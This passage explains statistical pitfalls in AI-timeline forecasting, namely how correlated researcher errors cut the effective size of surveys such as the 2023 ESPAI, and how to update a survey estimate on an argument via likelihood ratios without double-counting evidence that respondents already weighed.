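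Shared sources make a large sample much less valuable. Suppose n people make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between researchers' errors is 0.3, 91 respondents provide as much information as 3.25 independent ones. The 1,714 people who gave usable answers about HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI would provide only as much as 3.33. Nobody knows the real correlation, but if researchers share many of their errors, surveying thousands more of them would add almost no information.

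The same problem arises when someone combines a survey with an argument. Suppose a survey gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. A reader then finds an argument and judges that evidence this strong would be three times as likely to exist if AGI were going to arrive by 2035 as if it weren't. This factor of three is called the likelihood ratio. To combine the two, the reader converts 20% into odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and multiplies them by 3 to get 0.75. Converted back into a probability, this is

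0.75 / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 43%

That is correct only if the survey respondents hadn't already considered the argument. If all of them had given it the same weight the reader does, their 20% estimate would already reflect it, and the reader should stay at 20%.

Now suppose that half the respondents had considered the argument, and that the two halves otherwise had the same views. The 20% is then an average of about 12% among those who hadn't considered it and 28% among those who had. The survey would have given 28% if everyone had considered the argument, so the reader should use that figure.

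The likelihood ratio is also a matter of judgement. If respondents knew the argument but gave it less weight than the reader does, they may have noticed a flaw, so the reader should find out why before raising the estimate. Survey teams could help by asking respondents which arguments they had considered and reporting separate dates for those who had considered each argument and those who hadn't. The published ESPAI results don't separate researchers who knew Cotra's argument from those who didn't, so nobody can tell how much it already influenced the 2047 date.
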